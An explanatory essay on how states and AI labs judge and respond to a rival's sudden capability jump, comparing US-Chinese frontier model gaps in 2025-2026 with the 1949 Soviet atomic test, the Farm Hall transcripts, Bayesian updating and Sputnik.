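# How governments and AI labs respond to evidence of a rival's sudden capability jump

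## What a capability jump is and who has to respond

A capability jump is an advance by one state or company that is much larger than its rivals expected at the time. The United States faced one in 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb well before most American analysts expected it to. Since 2025 the recurring cases have been in artificial intelligence, where a small number of American and Chinese companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. When one of these companies seems to leap forward, its competitors and several governments have to decide whether the leap is real, how to find out, whom to tell and what to do.

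Since the definition depends on expectations, it needs a baseline, and people use different ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. A model that matches this trend is better than its predecessors, but it isn't a jump to anyone who was following the trend. A model that scores 14 points above the trend is about a year ahead of it.

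For Chinese models, the usual baseline was a cruder estimate of how far China lagged behind the United States. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, was a jump relative to those estimates, even though, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), it came close to Anthropic's most advanced model without passing it.

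### Surprise, lead and decisive advantage

DeepSeek R1 came as a surprise when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and claimed to have trained it for about $6 million. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, then lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes career advice and interviews on AI risk. Yet R1 was not ahead of OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, R1 scores 139.3 and o1 scores 142.7, though the error ranges overlap slightly, so a tie is possible.

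A lead is how far one rival is ahead of another, and it doesn't have to surprise anyone. US companies built every model that topped Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and by then people expected this. A lead can also be alarming but brief. 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026, as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and says China should have an equally good model within months.

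A decisive capability is one that would give its holder a lasting advantage that rivals could not offset in time. Whether any AI system has one is disputed, but a hypothetical example is a lab whose model does AI research well enough to build its own successor, which then builds a better one, so that rivals fall further behind every month however hard they work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a model that codes on its own might start such a loop, because AI research is mostly software work. What counts as "in time" depends on the capability. A six-month lead in writing marketing copy brings in some revenue, but the same lead in breaking into computer networks could matter far more if the holder acts before defenders repair the flaws.

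People often confuse these ideas in public argument. After R1, they mistook a surprise for a lead and announced that China had caught up. It is harder to notice when someone treats a lead as a decisive advantage. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian infers from current policies that the unspoken one is "the larger, the better". Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Benchmarks keep showing China behind, but people then cite some other Chinese strength, such as an electricity supply about twice that of the United States, even though Chinese labs are short of chips and memory. Qian is probably right that no number of months would reassure everyone. Still, the worry has some basis, because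 a lead that compounds is worth more than its length in months suggests.

### The holder and the observer

The holder is the actor that has the new capability, or that others think has it. The observer is the rival state or lab that receives the evidence and must respond. These roles can switch quickly. American labs and officials were observers of DeepSeek in early 2025, and Beijing was an observer of Anthropic the following year.

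What outsiders can learn about a model depends first on how its developer releases it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the necessary hardware can run and test it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, offers a 2.8-trillion-parameter model for download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. OpenAI allows only approved security customers to use its closed model GPT-6 Cyber, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

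A rival lab is good at judging technical evidence. It can try a competitor's public model on the first day, and its engineers know from their own training runs roughly what a result should cost. It can also watch its own servers for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, with or without the owner's permission. The copying developer sends the stronger model millions of questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where it is visible) and trains its own model to imitate them. Only the company running the service can count these exchanges. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months.

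Governments can draw on intelligence services and customs records, and they can ask companies for access that no competitor would get. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British government. Axios reports that in April 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading US systems. A government may also have to decide what to do about its own country's labs. In June 2026, the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

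Labs and governments also face different risks. A lab can lose customers. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations for their stock-market debuts. A government worries about what an adversary could do with the model, even if its own companies are selling more than ever.

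A lab can hurry its next release, cut prices or make its models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and run classifiers that flag attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk cites an early Anthropic estimate that these measures cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, but adds that Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Governments, unlike labs, can also block chip purchases through export controls, which limit foreigners' access to technology, here mainly AI chips and models. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and since December 2024 US rules have barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese companies could still rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they could not buy. The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on such rentals, and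 Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

Governments also get much of their evidence from companies with something at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" and has argued for selling it more Nvidia chips. 80,000 Hours points out that this argument suits his business. He could still be right, but officials have to consider the source's interests when they hear a claim about a rival's progress.

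### From signal to response

An observer's handling of a possible jump breaks down into five steps.

1. A signal arrives. It may be a published model, a test score, a leak or, in the Soviet case, radioactive debris that an American aircraft collected.
2. The observer believes the signal or dismisses it, often before anyone has run a test.
3. The observer checks it, by testing the model where it can and by inference where it cannot.
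4. Someone decides who else will know. The holder can publish its advance or hide it, and an observer that has detected a hidden advance has the same choice about its own finding.
5. The observer chooses a response, which may be to do nothing.

In practice, people skip some steps and repeat others. In January 2025, investors went almost straight from signal to response. Anyone could download R1 and test what it could do, but nobody could confirm from the weights how much it had cost to train, and that cost was a large part of the shock. With Kimi, observers went through the steps more than once. Its July release persuaded many of them that the American lead had gone, but within four months its successor was well behind American models in new tests.

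### The distance between American and Chinese models in late 2026

Most estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models six to seven months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to the end of 2025 is seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch report that found a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months. ChinaTalk gives six to seven, but it starts from Epoch's figure, so the four figures are not all independent.

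Scores give a less settled picture. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first at 58, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. By late November the Kimi model stood at 47, so the gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in a month, although no Chinese model had got worse. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put the gap at 11 to 12 points, which fits October's leaders but leaves out Fable 5.2.

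The choice of test questions affects the result as much as the models do. Days before version 5 came out, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page showed the same model at 55 on the older version, fourth of 215 models. The change of version alone widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from three points to 12. Artificial Analysis now draws 60 per cent of the index from tests whose questions or answers it keeps private, so that developers cannot train for them. Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* says many labs buy training data for whichever benchmarks they trail on, and treats this as normal across the industry, including at American labs. It considers the published scores genuine, but judges GLM-5.3 to be probably narrower than its American rivals. Kimi's fall may therefore reflect training aimed at the old tests or weakness on the new ones, and the scores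 alone are not enough to tell which.

The gap looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. In July, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent and called it a record low, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent, also "the lowest on record". These figures clearly come from different records, since July's record low is higher than the gap reported in April.

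A percentage gap also means little without knowing the scale. Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, rates models with the Elo system from chess. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows that in the week to 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1488. The difference is 2.6 per cent, but that percentage is not meaningful because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. By the standard formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the Google model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. On the Artificial Analysis index that same month, the best Chinese score was 28 per cent below the best American one. The order of the models also differs between votes and tests, with Fable 5.2 first on the index but seventh on Arena.

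Tests on easy tasks do not show the gap between models. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing firm Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The price was $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 for Kimi K3 and $4.08 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. A business that needs simple sites like these may fairly conclude that China has caught up, and El Financiero, which carried the results, says China is already ahead by several key indicators. But the experiment did not measure what the strongest models can do at the limit of their ability, which is where a government would look for a decisive capability.

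All these comparisons use publicly available models. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months, a personal estimate by the writer, which brings the lead to eight or nine months. It also cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. If this is right, the gap depends heavily on how well the chip rules and the defences against copying hold. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach as much as nine months if they do.

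## The Soviet atomic test of 1949, from first signal to policy

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949 and kept it secret. President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September. In the 25 days between, American officials received a signal, argued about it, checked it and decided what to make public. The US government has since declassified enough of their papers for historians to follow them almost day by day. Burr (2009), who runs the nuclear documentation project at the National Security Archive, published many of these papers with a commentary.

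### The forecasts

Since 1945, American experts had been guessing when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The historian Michael Gordin collected the guesses of generals and scientists in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005) reviewed the intelligence estimates in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected first Soviet bomb | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
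| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | about 1951 | about 2 years |
| November 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | about 1951 | about 2 years |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years |
| December 1947 | US intelligence | probably not before 1953 | over 3 years |
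| July 1948 | US intelligence | most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | almost 4 years, or 10 months |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 16 months |
| 24 August 1949 | US intelligence | same as July 1948 | same |

The last forecast came out five days before the explosion. Steury points out that as the American analysts did more work, their estimates became more precise and less accurate.

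Groves knew more secrets than anyone else on the list, but his forecast was the least accurate. He secretly controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, through a trust that bought it for the United States and Britain, and he expected the Soviets to run short. He also thought that a country in ruins could not build the necessary industry. Gordin gives the physicists little credit for coming closer, because the shortages Groves counted on did slow the Soviet project more than anything else. Groves did not account for Stalin's ability to take factories from Eastern Europe and put resources into the bomb while his own population went without.

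The CIA's analysts also relied on uranium. They took their figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and trusted them over better evidence. From late 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The United States made only three to five tons of such calcium a year. The analysts understood what the shipments implied, but decided that a programme of that size was impossible because they believed the Soviets lacked the ore. In fact the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

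Gordin adds that the forecasts were poorly defined. "Five years" might mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. Forecasters seemed to agree, which was reassuring, but they were predicting different things.

### The filter paper

The United States almost had no means of detecting the test. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, discovered that nobody was watching for foreign atomic explosions. General Dwight Eisenhower gave the job to the air force that September. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, doubted that aircraft could collect usable debris a thousand miles from an explosion. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, American tests in the Pacific in 1948 proved him wrong. Northrup and Rock wrote in the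 CIA's internal journal in 1966 that the programme still had to fight for money, and that officials cut its initial request of $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million.

By the spring of 1949, weather planes were regularly flying with filter papers mounted outside. On 3 September, one flew from Japan to Alaska, and a paper exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. The air force had lowered that threshold from 100 a month before. The first paper would not have triggered an alert at the old threshold, but a second paper from the same plane, at 153 counts, would have.

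This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes. In the analysis centre in Washington, a chart from Friday's briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet bomb. The staff spent the Labor Day weekend following the measurements and sending out more planes. By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples, though the crews did not know what they were looking for. As the debris drifted towards Scotland, Truman allowed the air force to tell the British, who sent up their own planes. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September, so without the warning the British might have missed the debris.

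On 9 September the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a short memorandum, *Report of Surveilance* (Hillenkoetter, 1949). It listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, or waste or an explosion at a Soviet bomb plant. Hillenkoetter noted that a volcano in northern Japan had been active on 2 September and that nobody had confirmed a man-made explosion. He asked the few recipients to treat the report with caution.

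### How the chemists ruled out the alternatives

The filters went to Tracerlab, a private company with a laboratory in California. Its chemists dissolved them, separated out elements such as barium, cerium and zirconium, and measured how fast the radioactivity of each was fading. A nuclear explosion creates all its fission products (the fragments of split atoms) in the same instant, and each then decays at its own known rate. Barium-140 loses half its activity in about 13 days and zirconium-95 in about 64, so chemists can use the ratio between them to calculate when they formed. If several such ratios give the same date, the material came from one sudden event.

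This made the innocent explanations hard to defend. A volcano can release natural radioactivity, but it doesn't make fresh fission products. A reactor makes them over weeks or months, so their ages differ. The samples also contained neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. Tracerlab needed a reference sample to measure it properly, and Los Alamos made one over the weekend of 10 September. The result suggested that the device contained a large amount of ordinary uranium. The detection office concluded that the Soviets had wrapped a plutonium core in a uranium shell, as the Americans had in the Nagasaki bomb.

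Other groups checked the work with different samples. Los Alamos tested some of the debris itself, the British had their own filters, and the US Navy had been collecting radioactive rainwater in Alaska and Washington. A senior Los Alamos scientist quoted in Invention & Technology said that by 14 September, 95 per cent of the experts analysing the data were convinced it was a bomb.

Meanwhile, a Pentagon panel that knew nothing of the alert recommended cutting the detection budget. By 16 September the Pentagon's research board had ordered an end to further spending, and the detection office had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

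The office finished its report on 19 September. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, then chaired a panel of senior experts, including Oppenheimer, to judge whether a bomb had produced the evidence. The panel heard from the laboratories and the British, considered other explanations, and found most of them technically unlikely. The few that fit the chemistry would have needed enough plutonium for a bomb, so even these would have meant the Soviets were years ahead of the forecast.

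On 20 September the panel told General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force's chief of staff, that it believed an atomic bomb had gone off. Calculations of wind movements put the source between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a belt that runs from just west of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka. That day the CIA's estimates office, which was badly out of touch with the scientific work, issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

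### The seismic story and Truman's doubt

Northrup and Rock report that the American seismic network showed no shock from the Soviet Union and that at first the acoustic network showed nothing either. A later search of the acoustic records found weak signals at two stations, which helped to fix the place and time of the explosion. The filter paper was discovered on 3 September, and the debris in the sky clearly shows that the explosion was not underground. The archive documents thus contradict some popular accounts, such as HISTORY.com's *President Truman announces Soviets have exploded a nuclear device* (2009), which says that seismic activity recorded by American scientists on 3 September was unmistakably an underground nuclear test.

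The mistaken belief that seismographs detected the test may date from 1949. Truman didn't explain how the United States knew about the test, so newspapers speculated. The British scientist A. M. Low was already rejecting the seismograph theory in a New Zealand Press Association report of 27 September, *Grave Doubts Held*.

The HISTORY.com page also claims that Truman at first refused to believe the news and told his advisers to recheck the data. That is possible, and Groves, among others, wondered whether the navy's results were wrong or came from an accident. But the page gets the method of detection wrong, so it is weak evidence for what Truman said in private. Truman took the alert seriously enough to share it with the British well before the Bush panel met. The first report he received described the cause as still unknown, so asking for more checks at that point would have been ordinary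 prudence.

### Whether to announce it

At half past five on 19 September, a day before the Bush panel wrote its letter, the diplomat George Kennan called several State Department colleagues to his office. He told them that the president would soon announce an atomic explosion in Russia and asked them to prepare answers to likely questions. According to an account one of them wrote ten days later (Savage, 1949), they worked until eleven that night, checked their answers with the military chiefs on the 20th, and learned on the 21st that Truman wasn't ready to make the announcement.

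Savage took the finished document to the White House that evening and discussed the arguments with Charles Ross, the president's press secretary. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, advised against announcing yet. Ross thought a presidential statement would make the event too dramatic, and that with strikes threatening, Americans already had about as much bad news as they could take. Some officials also wanted a few more days for a fuller chemical analysis.

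Staying silent carried the risk that someone else would announce the test first. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, says the White House wanted to pre-empt any triumphant announcement from the Kremlin. In Northrup and Rock's account, officials were still discussing the text and timing on 23 September when a telephone caller warned that a rumour of the test was spreading and would be on the street within an hour, so the statement had to go out at once. According to Savage, the State Department heard at nine that morning that Truman would speak at eleven. If so, the White House had at least two hours' notice, and the rumour probably settled an argument that was already moving towards disclosure.

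Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, told the public that the United States had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. He did not give the date or say how the explosion had been detected. He said that his government had always expected other nations to develop atomic energy, and repeated his call for international control of it. The statement was true but omitted that his intelligence services had expected the Soviet bomb to come almost four years later than it did.

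### Moscow's reply

The announcement seems to have stunned the Soviet leadership, which did not know that the United States could detect a test. A senior Soviet delegate at the United Nations said it was the first he had heard of it, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *"Crucial Drama" Seen* (1949).

The official news agency, TASS, replied within days without admitting to a test. It said the Soviet Union was building power stations, mines, canals and roads, which required large-scale blasting with the latest technical means, and that this might have attracted attention abroad. It also claimed that the country had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947, citing a speech that November in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov said the secret had long ceased to exist. The statement's English version suggested more strongly than the Russian one that the Soviets had had a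 usable bomb in 1947.

Officials in Washington doubted this. They told reporters that the Soviets could hardly have had a bomb without testing it, and that American instruments would have detected any earlier test. Their first argument was good, but they were too confident in the second, since in 1947 the air force had only just been given the job of watching for tests and had no working network.

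Gordin thinks both Soviet positions were meant to deter an American attack. Moscow claimed to have the bomb already, and after August 1949 it kept silent while it built a stockpile. Burr adds that Moscow feared giving the United States a reason to speed up its own programme.

### What the test changed

In January 1950 Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. On 14 April officials completed NSC-68, a report that called for a huge increase in military spending. Historians treat the Soviet test as one cause of these decisions, although both are often described simply as the response to it. Burr calls the test one of the stimuli for NSC-68. Invention & Technology links the hydrogen bomb decision to both the test and the communist victory in China, which came in the same weeks and raised the prospect of a nuclear-armed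 Soviet-Chinese alliance.

Some advocates of the hydrogen bomb also didn't need the Soviet test to persuade them. The physicist Edward Teller had been arguing for the bomb for years, and Strauss, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, called it potentially critical against a large enemy force. The Soviet test probably brought the decisions forward and weakened their opponents, but because China was in the news at the same time, nobody can say how much of either decision the test explains.

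The test's effects on intelligence are easier to trace. Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* records that officials who had resisted the detection programme's budget now gave the air force the money for a full network. In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had not been taken by surprise and had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from the earliest date the CIA had considered possible. The chairman then read out the "most probable" date, mid-1953, and a Republican senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The CIA's estimates office closed the next year, after it had also failed to foresee the Korean War.

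Air force analysts quickly made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet capability. In early October they reported that Soviet bombers could already carry atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return. Even at the end of 1951, the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs it could deliver.

Burr argues that the bomb also emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. If so, the American planners who feared a more aggressive Soviet Union had reason to, even though they overestimated its arsenal.

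### Spies or Soviet science

At the October hearing, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have found the best way to build a bomb without outside help. Hillenkoetter answered that Soviet scientists were very good. A few months later the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and passed its secrets to Moscow, and spying has been a popular explanation ever since. HISTORY.com mentions spies and captured German scientists but not Soviet scientists.

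The first Soviet bomb closely resembled the Nagasaki one, and Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. On that estimate, they would have tested in 1950 or 1951 without it, still well before the CIA's estimate of mid-1953, so spying explains at most about half of the CIA's error. The rest came from underestimating Soviet uranium, industry and science, and the help that the Soviets got from German specialists, American publications and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

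Steury found that as late as July 1950, CIA analysts still wrongly believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the American project. Many other Americans found theft easier to accept than the idea that Soviet science was strong, which helped keep scientific intelligence on the Soviet Union poor well into the 1950s. Harold Urey, an American Nobel laureate in chemistry, said the day after the announcement that other scientists could do what Americans did, so it had been foolish to worry so much about keeping the secret.

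### Why the evidence was easier to read than it is for AI

A nuclear explosion in the open air is a single event that scatters material its maker cannot recover. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington, told Moscow about the American detection system in 1949, but the Soviets could do little with the warning. The Americans detected another Soviet test in September 1951, although they got the date wrong by a day in their first analysis and missed the uranium-235 in the bomb.

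The Americans also knew what to look for, because they had built the same kind of weapon and studied debris from their own tests. They were watching only one adversary. The debris showed that the Soviets could make a bomb, but not how many they had. Gordin notes that the forecasts failed even under these favourable conditions, and that people trying to predict AGI, an AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, cannot specify exactly what they are predicting.

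An AI model kept in-house leaves no such debris. A rival may see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but these don't show how good the resulting model is. Other labs and governments may therefore learn of the advance only through an announcement, a leak or a spy.

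## Why evidence is disbelieved, and why it is sometimes believed too readily

An announcement, a leak or a spy's report can be wrong, so the observer has to decide how far to believe it. Under Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, that should depend on the prior, which is how likely the jump seemed before the signal came, and on how much more often such a signal appears when a jump is real than when it isn't.

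### How much one signal is worth

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. A government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival lab has leapt ahead. It then gets a report of a kind that arrives 80 per cent of the time when there has been a leap and 10 per cent of the time when there hasn't. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would have leapt ahead in 50, and the government would get the report in 40 of those. In the other 950 it would get a false report 95 times. Of the 135 reports, 40 would be true, so the government's belief should rise to about 30 per cent:

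P(jump | signal) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

A more sceptical government that started at 0.5 per cent should raise its estimate only to about 4 per cent after reading the same report. The two governments disagree because they started with different beliefs, not because either is reasoning badly, and rereading the report won't reduce their disagreement.

New evidence will raise both governments' estimates of the chance that the leap is real. The first government starts at about 5 per cent and the sceptical one at about 0.5 per cent. The report is eight times as likely if the leap is real as if it is not, so it multiplies each government's odds by eight. A second independent report of the same strength multiplies them by eight again, which takes the first government to about 77 per cent and the sceptical one to about 24 per cent.

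A warning can justify action even if it is probably false. The air force analysts who received the 112th alert in September 1949 had seen 111 false ones, so they had good reason to doubt it. But failing to detect a Soviet bomb would have been far worse than sending up more planes for another false alarm.

The 77 per cent figure holds only if the second report could have turned out differently from the first. If one newspaper copies another, its article will appear whether or not the leap happened, and belief should stay at 30 per cent. If the second reporter also spoke to somebody new, the right figure is between 30 and 77 per cent. Repetition is easy to mistake for independent evidence with AI, because one company's announcement can set off hundreds of articles, a fall in its rivals' share prices and several worried speeches, all of which trace back to the same claim. A developer's benchmark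 scores aren't fully independent either, since training aimed at tests could raise all of them at once. The chemists of 1949 had more independent evidence, because the British and the US Navy had collected their own samples.

### Common sources of error

People often anchor on an old forecast, adjusting it too little when new evidence comes in. The CIA's estimates office still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb on the day the Bush panel reported one. Bayes' rule gives weight to earlier beliefs, so adjusting slowly isn't always a mistake, but it is when the earlier belief rested on very little evidence, as the uranium estimates did.

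Another error is to assume that a rival works the same way you do. Observers who have tried something and found it too hard or too expensive tend to conclude that nobody else can have done it. This error is hard for them to notice because their experience is real evidence, but only about one way of doing the work with one budget.

Observers also attribute a rival's success to theft or cheating, as many Americans did in 1949. A writer for the Sinica Podcast suggests that an old stereotype of Chinese people as copycats affects how Americans react to Chinese technology. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, objects to the common claim that everything China builds in AI is effectively stolen. He accepts that Chinese labs use distillation but also sees real innovation.

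The theft explanation is often partly true, but it can mislead people who use it to predict what happens next. They may assume that a rival can only copy, and so will never pull ahead, when it may also have ideas of its own. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting" to "theft", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. The term covers stolen secrets and distillation. It also covers reading American researchers' blog posts and using methods that American labs have shown to work, which is how most science and engineering proceeds.

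Organisations have their own reasons to wait or to raise the alarm. Officials can always wait and ask for more data, but they have to defend an alarm as soon as they raise it. Organisations benefit from raising the alarm, however, when money or policy depends on it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the fear of China. While answering to the Senate for a Facebook privacy scandal in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America must win the AI war.

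The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though nobody can say how much of the increase was due to the companies' warnings. The Transformer article accepts that some of the people giving these warnings are sincere.

### Farm Hall, August 1945

In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. They included Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent physicist in the German uranium project. Bernstein and Cassidy write in *Bomb Apologetics* that the Germans believed they were far ahead of the Allies in nuclear research.

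Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the British officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb. Hahn was so distressed that the officer had to calm him with alcohol before he could tell the others. Heisenberg asked whether the report had used the word "uranium". When told that it hadn't, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that "some dilettante in America" had fooled the authorities with something that didn't really work.

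Hahn, who had thought a bomb was 20 years away, told Heisenberg that they were second-raters and that the Americans must be 50 years ahead. A little later he was ready to bet on Heisenberg's theory that the bomb was a bluff.

Heisenberg's doubts rested on a technical belief that he hadn't checked. He could imagine that the Americans had ten tons of slightly enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs. Hahn asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself. Late that night he admitted that he had never worked out the amount, because he had never believed that anyone could get pure uranium-235.

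Some of the others were quicker. Paul Harteck, a chemist, pointed out over dinner that the Allies might have made their explosive in a reactor, and Karl Wirtz correctly guessed one of the methods the Americans had used to separate uranium. The German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records Heisenberg's remark that an invention can surprise only people who have had nothing to do with it. He found it odd to be surprised after working on the subject for five years.

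At nine o'clock they all listened to the official announcement and were stunned. It described an enormous industrial project, which a bluff would hardly have needed. The conversation then moved from whether the Americans had built a bomb to how they had done it. Harteck suggested they might have used 100,000 machines, each separating a milligram of uranium-235 a day. Heisenberg agreed, now that he had heard 180,000 people had worked on the project. Harteck said this was a hundred times more than the Germans had.

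They then blamed their failure on a lack of money and manpower and on the state's lack of trust in its scientists. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Hahn didn't believe him, and Erich Bagge privately called the idea absurd. But the idea spread, and another of the ten, Max von Laue, later called it the *Lesart*, or "version", that the group worked out over meals. Bernstein and Cassidy reject it, partly because Weizsäcker had given the German army's weapons office an idea for a nuclear explosive during the war.

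Heisenberg's memory of his earlier view also seems to have changed. On the evening of 6 August he said that a Foreign Office contact had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could have a uranium bomb, and that he had answered no "with complete conviction". The next day he said that a senior SS official had asked him the same question in July 1944 and that he had called it absolutely possible. These may have been two conversations, but he can hardly have been sure of both answers at about the same time.

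That same night, having just learned how badly they had underestimated one rival, Weizsäcker and Wirtz agreed that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb within ten years. The Soviets had one in four. Heisenberg was more careful and told Hahn that the Soviets had good physicists who could build one too.

The Farm Hall transcripts are unusually good evidence because the speakers weren't talking for posterity. According to The New York Review of Books, the British government kept the transcripts secret for nearly 50 years. But the British agents transcribed only what seemed useful to them, and ten prisoners with reputations to protect aren't a typical sample of experts. The transcripts show that experts can dismiss true news about their own subject, but not how often this happens.

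### Sputnik and the missile gap

In 1957 the Americans read too much into two real Soviet achievements. On 26 August the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of declassified papers, say that the United States responded with new science studies, financial aid for students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

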